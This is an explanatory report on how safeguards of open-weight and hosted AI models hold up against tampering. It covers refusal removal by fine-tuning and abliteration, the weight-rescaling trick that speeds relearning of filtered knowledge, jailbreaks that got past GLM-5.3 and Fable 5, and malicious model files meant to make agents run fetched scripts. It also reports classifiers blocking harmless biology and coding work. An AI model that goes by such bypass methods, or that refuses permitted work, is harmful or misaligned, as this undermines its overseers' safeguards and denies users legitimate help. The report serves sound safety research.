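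TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals than at restricting knowledge. After tampering, an ordinary Llama 3 assistant complied with 72.5% of harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 63.9% for the TAR version. TAR also lowered the assistant's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3, even before any tampering.

Later the same year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cautioned against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarizes tests of TAR by Qi, Wei and colleagues and by another group, which found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and left the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

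The pattern extends well beyond TAR. Casper and colleagues note that people who propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, whereas the best result they know of from outside testers is several hundred steps. The comparison is a little unfair, because each step usually uses several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps use 4,800 examples. The outside figure still deserves more trust, because people who build a defence tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind.

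In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues searched for the most effective settings of each attack on each defended model. They rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models of 8 billion parameters, two of them assistants. Under malicious attacks, four of the defences left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended score on both assistants. Two others cut the Llama models' score on a knowledge test from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, and attackers could still push the average harm score to 0.70 or more. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama 3 assistant and had no effect on the other two models.

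TamperBench also tested a TAR model released by the method's developers. Its worst-case harm score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary Llama 3 assistant's, but its knowledge score had already fallen from about 0.45 to about 0.18 before any tampering. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of that drop. The small reduction in harm is roughly what one would expect from TAR's own results on refusals. It conflicts less with the strong quiz results, because TamperBench measures whether a model helps with harmful requests, not whether it has forgotten a subject.

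Some defences hold against a weak attack. Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 updates and to data that was only 2% harmful, and tuned the defences for that case. One defence, Booster, then cut the harm score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every setting of the two defences they tuned gave a score of at least 0.82. A customer who trains a model on a large, carelessly assembled dataset is closer to the weak attack, so these defences may offer some protection against accidental removal of safeguards.

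### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

TAR and competing methods all start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. If such a model refuses to share it, an attacker only has to bring out what the model knows. Teaching a model a subject it never learned requires suitable training material as well as computing time.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect of filtering training data by training language models from scratch with and without text on dual-use biology, which has uses in both medicine and weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. That much text comes from hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter had to use little computation per document. Its first stage searched each document for 6,178 technical terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks. In the less strict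 versions of the filter, a small language model then read the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. The strictest version removed every flagged document. Even the most compute-intensive version increased the computation needed for training by less than 1%.

The strict filter discards a lot of ordinary science. Its list includes "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". In a test collection of papers and web pages, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. It removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a final phase richer in scientific text. Filtering had little effect on general ability, with an average score of 55.5% over four standard tests, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model. Developers can only apply this safeguard before training, so anyone with a finished model would have to start again.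 The project's training runs took place under a computing contract worth $476,000.

The researchers measured what the filter had removed with the biology part of the WMDP quiz, where a model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer without seeing the question. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one about 35%. In a harder format, which scores each answer separately instead of showing the choices side by side, the filter lowered the score from 36% to 24%, the level of guessing. Even the unfiltered model was weak, scoring 43% where an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 65%, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a commercial model.

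O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned them on 24,453 scientific papers for two passes, or about 10,000 updates and 305 million tokens. The models substantially resisted this training throughout, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it rapidly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics.

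The attack's ten thousand updates took about 17 hours on two processors, roughly 0.2% of the 15,600 or so processor-hours needed to train one of the models. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred updates can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They put more weight on the difficulty of finding good teaching material, and point out that the WMDP collections and quizzes cost over $200,000 to make. That price is weak evidence about an attacker's costs, since researchers can now get the biology collection by registering for it. Truly dangerous material may be much harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much harder. In March 2026 Casper and colleagues, who include the filtering study's two lead authors, still considered it unclear whether the need for data is a meaningful bottleneck. They also noted that attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes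 and cost tens of dollars.

Filtering also seems to work for some kinds of harm and not others. O'Brien and colleagues examined a smaller model that another team had trained without toxic and harmful text. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and it was easier to make misbehave with a prompt full of bad examples. They suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, which a developer can remove, whereas rudeness or a willingness to comply needs no particular facts and can come from almost anywhere. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has worked better for whole fields of science than for niche topics, and that one evaluation found the filtering in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, ineffective.

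O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had another model rewrite the biology papers with errors and added the results to the final phase of training. This did not help, and it often raised the filtered models' quiz scores. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

### The dispute over filtering

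In October 2026 Rosati and colleagues challenged the filtering result with both theory and experiments. Their theoretical argument is that a model can know nothing about a subject and still learn it almost at once. For example, a model might output a × x, where x is 1 or −1, the correct answer is x itself, and a starts at zero. Its output is at first always zero, which reveals nothing about the answer. One update with a step size of 1 sets a to 1, and the model is then always right. A language model that knows ordinary biology well may be in a similar position, because what it learned from permitted text can make the forbidden material easier to learn.

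The experiment relies on a quirk of how language models store what they have learned. To work out how much each token should influence the others, a model multiplies two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Multiplying all the weights that produce the queries by 8 and dividing those that produce the keys by 8 leaves every product, and so every output, unchanged. But fine-tuning will proceed differently, because the effect of changing one factor depends on the size of the other. For example, 6 can be written as 2 × 3 or as 16 × 0.375, and adding 0.1 to the second factor gives 6.2 in the first case and 7.6 in the second. Under the simplest training algorithm, a scale of 8 makes updates to the keys 64 times as effective and updates to the queries 1/64 as effective. Researchers have to find by experiment which effect is stronger in a real model.

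Rosati and colleagues took two of the published Deep Ignorance models, one unfiltered and one strictly filtered, and fine-tuned each on 1,173 of the biology quiz questions. They held back 100 questions to test what each model had learned. Each run lasted 293 updates. The table gives averages over three runs, except the number of updates, which is a median.

| Model | Scale | Updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, held-back questions |
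|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 (as released) | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 (as released) | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

As released, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered model and ended well behind it. Rescaling the filtered model by 8 took a single pass over the relevant weights, with no training and no data, and brought it level with the unfiltered model on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model by 1/24 made it learn more slowly than the filtered model, even though it had been trained on everything the filter would have removed.

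Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported for filtering is an artefact of how the weights are scaled, and that filtering may have little or no effect once this is taken into account. Their evidence does not support a conclusion this strong, because they sped up only the filtered model. A fair comparison, as their own definition implies, would use the fastest attack on each model. The table shows the unfiltered model only as released and in a slowed-down version, and it might well have learned faster at some other scale. Even so, it kept a six-point lead on the held-back questions, though with 100 questions and three runs that lead could be chance.

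The attack also differed from the one O'Brien and colleagues used: it trained on quiz questions instead of scientific papers, and for 293 updates instead of 10,000. The questions came from the full quiz, including ones other models could answer from the choices alone, so some of what the models learned may have been quiz technique. The filtered model as released finished at 45.3% on the held-back questions, about the same score as always picking the longest answer. The experiment covered one pair of models from one family, so it is too early to say how far the result applies to others.

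The discussion in the same paper makes the more moderate claim that removing information may well slow an attacker down but cannot by itself guarantee that it will. Changing the scale raised the unfiltered model's recovery time by 80% without changing its outputs. This would not work as a safeguard, because an attacker could reverse the change just as easily. But it means that a recovery time measured with one training set-up may reflect the set-up as much as the model. The effect can be larger where a developer has tried to erase knowledge after training. In a single comparison on a very small model, Rosati and colleagues cut the recovery time from 280 updates to 25 by rescaling alone.

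Other work from the same autumn supports the view that filtering delays the recovery of an ability, and that the length of the delay depends on the model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins selectively weakened the models on tasks involving viruses, with a larger effect in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, but larger models needed more computing to recover it.

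In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to lengthen the delay by suppressing a subject during pretraining as well as filtering it out. Between rounds of ordinary training, they made updates that raised the model's loss on medical text. To match an unfiltered model at 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as after filtering alone. Varying the strength of the suppression showed that larger models had a better trade-off between this resistance and ability on the remaining text. The 20-fold gain over filtering is large, but it was measured for one kind of fine-tuning, and the fastest attack could be considerably quicker.

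### Supplying what the model lacks

An attacker may not need to train a filtered model on the missing knowledge, because the model can use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 quiz questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave their models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even though the abstract contained the answer, but every defence failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

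How much this matters depends on who is searching. O'Brien and colleagues observe that anyone who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help. But a beginner may not know which document to look for or how to apply it. Human experts find specialist information on the web more easily than beginners do. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of language models, in which case a model ignorant of biology would also be worse at researching it. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. If they are right, filtering would keep some of its value even when the model has a search engine.

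Prompts and documents are also easy to change. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure because someone who runs a model on their own computer can manipulate its prompts or internal activity much more easily, without altering the weights. A long recovery time does not slow down someone who uses these methods instead of fine-tuning.

The same weakness can be useful to a provider that keeps its model's weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a provider could train a model without dual-use biology and connect it to a database on the subject only for users it trusts. A vaccine researcher would get the full service, and the provider could withdraw that access by disconnecting the database.

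## What happens to the default when weights are published

A provider that keeps its weights private can disconnect a database, tighten a filter or close an account at any time after launch. A developer that publishes the weights can't do any of this to downloaded copies.

### What the developer gives up

Suppose a customer of a hosted model starts asking for help breaking into a hospital's network. The provider's filter may block the requests. If it doesn't, staff may notice the pattern in the provider's records, and they can then close the account. If the customer has found a wording that gets past the model's refusals, the provider can retrain the model and move every customer to the corrected version. If the same person runs a downloaded model at home, the developer never receives the requests and has no account to close. The developer may learn about the wording some other way and publish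 a corrected version, but someone misusing the old version has no reason to install it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accepts that nobody can roll back an open release. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* does describe two partial remedies. A developer can halt downloads to slow the model's spread, and can offer a safer replacement so that the old model falls out of use sooner. Some developers also publish filters with the weights. Users can easily disable these filters, but AISI considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

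A malware case from November 2026 shows the limits of halting downloads. The security firm Malspark found five collections of harmful model files on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and share models. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three were meant to make AI agents fetch a script from the internet and run it. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026). That day, one of the files was still available from another distributor, Ollama, whose page showed 173 downloads. Anyone who had already downloaded a file also still had it. Those people would want to delete the files once they learned what was inside, but someone who has sought out a model without safeguards will want to keep it.

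### One person pays and the rest download

Removing a model's refusals takes some money and skill, but only one person has to do it. Others can then download the altered copy without knowing anything about fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues had a budget of $200 for this in 2023. Spread over 1,000 downloads, that is 20 cents each, plus the cost of the download.

The developer also can't rely on most users being well-behaved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50,000 people download a model and each has a one in 10,000 chance of removing the safeguards and sharing the result. The chance that at least one of them does so is

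1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Tamper resistance could delay the first altered copy, but it does not slow the people who download that copy once it is public. In the first example, a defence that made removal a hundred times as expensive would raise the cost from 20 cents to $20 per user, provided somebody was willing to spend the $20,000. If nobody was, the defence might prevent the altered copy from being made.

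In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The labels were "uncensored", "heretic" (the name of a removal tool) and "abliterated", which usually means that someone has erased the direction in the model's internal activations associated with refusing requests. The count is a rough estimate of how many such models are available, because it may include several versions of the same model and misses altered copies without these labels. It also does not measure how many people use the models or what they use them for.

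Size still gives the largest models some protection. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, has 753 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a common format, it needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But a business can run such a model for customers who lack the hardware. famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) describes a startup called Abliteration AI, which by 8 September was selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 whose refusals it said it had weakened itself. Z.ai's weights had been due only around 28 August. The startup does not offer the altered weights for download, so it could in principle monitor requests and close accounts, as Z.ai can for its own service, but it markets the model as carrying out tasks that others decline.

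Downloading an altered copy can be risky. At least four of the five malicious collections that Malspark found had "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names. People looking for a model without safeguards may have to trust a stranger's file, which adds a little unplanned friction to switching.

### The platform's rules and the makers' defence

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker points out, a person who removes a model's safeguards has not necessarily designed it for any of these purposes. The platform therefore has to judge intent, and the clearest evidence is often how the maker advertises the model. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had labelled for offensive cyber operations. Another altered GLM-5.3 by the same person, without those words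 in its name, was still on the platform in November. Users had to accept conditions to download it, and the maker claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

Such enforcement can deter open advertising, but a maker can get around it by choosing a blander name. A rule against all altered copies would be easier to apply, but it would also catch people with ordinary reasons for wanting one. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the removal tool Heretic, calls safety training "censorship" and says that removing it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Weidmann also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, presents that claim alongside the views of several critics. Catherine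 Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the potential benefits do not justify the risk and says that whoever releases such a model loses control of it.

The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward thinks unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities, and that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. But he sees a difference between criminals doing so and someone offering unrestricted models to everybody. This seems the strongest argument for platform rules, which cannot stop a capable person from removing safeguards but can make the resulting model harder for others to find. Andrew Arditi, whose research made the removal method widely known, would like ways of customising models that leave some safeguards in place.

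### Kimi K3: a default that did not stop the work

Someone who wants to misuse a model gains little from altering it if the original already helps them. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found this kind of default in GLM-5.3's predecessor, which Z.ai published in June 2026. CAISI asked the model 30 questions with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten practical tasks in which an agent works step by step to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. The model's refusals seem to have depended on how openly a request stated its purpose, so an attacker could avoid them by leaving the purpose out.

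Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, became available on 16 July 2026, with its weights to follow by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model in the interval. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. For this kind of work, publishing the weights therefore removed hardly any protection from refusals, but it did remove Moonshot's ability to watch for such use and stop it.

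How much harm the model could do is a separate matter. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome and awards credit for each stage an exploit reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

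The institutes also tested the model in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulation was easier than a real network in some respects, since nobody was defending it and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

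### GLM-5.3: two weeks of testing

For its next release, GLM-5.3, Z.ai instead said on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

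Z.ai had reason to be cautious. In its own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 had scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%. The best hosted models were still well ahead, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 78.0%. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws but had not intended it to improve so much at exploiting them.

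During the two weeks, vetted security partners evaluated the model. Only the weights were delayed; customers could already use the model through Z.ai's own service, with subscriptions starting at $18 a month. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training affects the weights, so testing the screening and monitoring improved Z.ai's service more than the open release.

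In late September, researchers at Anthropic published their own tests of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. When the researchers removed GLM-5.3's restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. It also produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

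Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in this comparison. The comparison is also between a hosted product, which can have filters around it, and a model that anyone can run without them. It fairly represents the choice a misuser faces, but it is weaker evidence about whose safety training is better. The results suggest that removing the restrictions added little, because simple techniques already worked most of the time.

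The compliance figures measure whether the model will try, while the 12% measures how often it succeeds. Once a model complies with every request, an attacker can get more from it only by making it more capable. Z.ai had just more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score through fine-tuning alone, producing GLM-5.3. Few misusers have anything like Z.ai's resources, but the weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, and no test of the released model would have shown how much more capable further training could make it.

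### Testing the worst altered version

If anyone can alter a published model, its developer should judge it by the most dangerous version that someone could plausibly make from it. Let h(m) be a measure of how much harm a model m could help someone do, and let A be the set of alterations within reach of the attackers whom the developer is worried about. An ordinary safety test measures h(m). A worst-case test estimates

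W(m) = max { h(a(m)) : a in A },

the highest value over all those alterations. Nobody can try every alteration, so in practice the developer has a skilled team attack the model and treats the best result as an estimate of W. That estimate is likely to be too low, since someone else may find a better attack.

OpenAI ran such a test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. Besides removing the refusals, they tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them, giving it access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks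 into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text.

The altered gpt-oss still performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it was not a substantial advance. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The design addresses the main weakness of ordinary testing, which can rate a model as safe merely because it refuses dangerous requests. But OpenAI was testing its own product and could use only the methods and data it had in 2025. Published weights stay the same while tools and training material improve, so the most dangerous version someone could make from them may become more dangerous every year. A developer who wants the result to hold in later years has to leave a safety margin.

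AISI calls worst-case testing with hostile fine-tuning a crucial step before an open release. Its researchers' best guess is that the two most important techniques available are filtering the training data and auditing with full access to the model. Evaluations in 2026 often did not include such worst-case testing. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its trained-in safeguards in place, and described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 likewise covers the model with its own safeguards and describes no hostile fine-tuning. Z.ai's partners evaluated GLM-5.3 before the weights came out, but may not have attacked the weights. Anthropic removed that model's restrictions only after publication, when the result could no longer affect the decision to release it.

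Not testing an altered copy of Kimi K3 limited some of the institutes' findings more than others. Testing the original model was enough to show that its refusals failed to stop offensive work, but the institutes would have needed an altered copy to learn how far above 32% a determined team could raise its ExploitBench score.

### The case for publishing anyway

Publishing weights has large benefits, several of which come from the same loss of control that creates the risk. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. It can also keep using the exact version it has tested, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a hosted model. Although AISI warns about open-weight systems, it calls them "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". It credits them with increasing transparency, letting many more people look for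 faults, and making the market less concentrated.

Safety research depends especially on published weights. Arditi and colleagues could study refusal inside 13 models because they had the weights, and Hossain and colleagues needed the weights of 21 models to compare attacks on them. Government testers also benefit. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without using Z.ai's service. For Kimi K3, whose weights were not yet public, the institutes could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

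The main argument about risk is that one should compare an open model with what people could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out this argument and calls the difference marginal risk. Someone who claims that open models make a certain crime easier should first describe the threat precisely, then establish how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope. Only then can they show what open models add, how hard it would be to defend against the addition, and which assumptions the conclusion depends on. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most of the studies had skipped some steps, and that the evidence was too thin to establish the marginal risk for many kinds of harm.

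A model that explains how to write a fraudulent email adds little risk if a search engine or an older model does the same. In the notation above, the marginal risk of a new model is roughly W(new model) minus the highest W among the alternatives a misuser already has. In its study, OpenAI made this comparison between the altered gpt-oss and other open-weight models.

The difficulty is deciding which alternatives to compare an open model with. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that alarm about open models may exceed the threat. It notes that Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage of any ExploitBench task, while the best hosted models reached it on an average of 20. But AISI and CAISI tested those hosted models with their outer safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do. A criminal choosing a model in July 2026 could use GLM-5.2 without restrictions or a more capable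 hosted model with filters around it. For that person, the relevant change is from GLM-5.2's 24% to Kimi K3's 32%, a modest but real increase.

A cheaper model can increase risk without any new capabilities if the lower price lets an attacker try many more targets. When GLM-5.2 came out, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) put its running cost at roughly half that of the leading US models in its comparison. CAISI later measured GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities as lower than those of the same models.

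Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge a single release, but when developers release models in quick succession, someone also has to track the total increase in risk. GLM-5.2 scored about 24% on ExploitBench in June, Kimi K3 about 32% in July and GLM-5.3 about 54% in August. Moonshot could say that Kimi K3 added only eight points to what was already public, and Z.ai could say that GLM-5.3 added 22, but over the summer the best published model's score more than doubled. Nobody can withdraw the earlier weights, so each release permanently raises the baseline for the next.

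## Hosted models that run the same weights under different safeguards

A provider that keeps its weights private can sell one model in several configurations and move customers between them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters against dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure, with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Anthropic charged the same for both. It also planned a third version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry filters off but the cybersecurity filters on.

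Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. It had given the previous version, Mythos Preview, to only a handful of organisations. Fable 5's weights still had the dangerous capabilities, so the case for selling it to everyone depended largely on the new filters.

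### The path of a request

Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 are smaller AI systems called classifiers, which look for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable 5's answers). When a classifier detects one of these, for example in a request for help breaking into a company's network, the system passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Customers can choose a plain refusal instead, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

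With this fallback, an attacker who sets off a classifier gets at most what Opus 4.8 would have given anyone. A student who sets it off with a harmless question about cells still gets a decent answer, which makes it easier for Anthropic to use classifiers that are often wrong.

At launch the classifiers stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they step in during 4% of sessions and that one session in 10,000 is malicious. Even if they catch every malicious session, the share of interventions that are justified is

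0.0001 / 0.04 = 0.25%,

or one in 400.

Anthropic deliberately accepts many false alarms from the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests. It sorts these requests into four categories. The classifiers should block everything in the "prohibited" category, such as writing ransomware, and in "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing, where a company hires someone to break into its own systems. They should let through benign requests, such as debugging, and most low-risk ones, but they still block a large fraction of the low-risk category as a safety margin. A penetration tester and a criminal may well send the same request, and a classifier can't reliably tell from the text whether the system's owner agreed to it.

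The last step is logging. Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services, so investigators can spot an attack spread over many requests that each look innocent. It then deletes nearly all of the data, so a victim who discovers a break-in two months later may find the record gone. Anthropic has also begun to make exceptions. Its *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduces the next version of the model, describes a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure and by default leaves any human review to the customer. This protects confidential business data but relies on the customer to investigate its own staff.

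Because the classifiers are separate from the model, Anthropic can change which requests they catch without retraining the model. When Fable 5 launched, its classifiers sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, which cut these fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. With Fable 5.1, the company began to let the public use the model to search for software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them, and its cybersecurity filters intervened about 60% less often per session.

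Benchmarks give some idea of how much the filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, although they are the same model. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Before and after release

Before the launch, Anthropic offered outside researchers rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. But the UK's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period.

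The partner's test used single messages, but a determined attacker will keep trying. In another test, an automated attacker had 400 turns and could start again or go back whenever a classifier blocked it. Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models did, though the tasks were mostly simple. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic tasks, but it accepted that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It said it aimed to make the remaining ones so slow and costly to find that it could detect and stop attackers before they succeeded.

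Three days after the launch, the US government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. In their tests, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the finding. The company reports that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The comparison is important, but it comes from the company whose product was at stake.

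Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The Amazon report doesn't really contradict the tests before launch, because those concentrated on universal jailbreaks and Amazon reported a narrow one. Thousands of hours of searching for universal jailbreaks provide little evidence about how many narrow ones remain.

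### Grading a safeguard failure

The government and the company disagreed about how serious the finding was, and the industry had no common way to measure severity. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

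Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort does it take to get from the technique to a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker obtain the technique?

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance when no fix will be available soon, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and the finding is CJS-0.

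Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

By this standard, the Amazon finding would also be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that every other model could do the same. The scale in effect measures marginal risk. As with open-weight models, the drawback is that the baseline keeps rising. The rating also depends on who tests the alternatives.

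### Models trained to refuse less

OpenAI also gives vetted defenders a more permissive service, but partly by changing the model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The public gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with filters that intervene less often, and a smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to refuse less.

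Three months later, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and measured how often each version would respond to advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports these results:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, with standard filters | 1.5% |
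| GPT-5.6 Sol with filters lifted for vetted users | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Lifting the filters changed the result by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the restraint on these requests came from the model's own training. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult requests. Lifting filters helps more with ordinary defensive work, such as reproducing a published flaw to check that a fix works.

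A model that refuses fewer requests isn't necessarily more capable. OpenAI did not expect the first GPT-5.5-Cyber to beat the general model on every test. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version in June. That version was also trained for skill, and it turned known flaws into working exploits in 39.5% of one benchmark's tasks, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed the general model on that benchmark but was worse at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, possibly because its reports were shorter.

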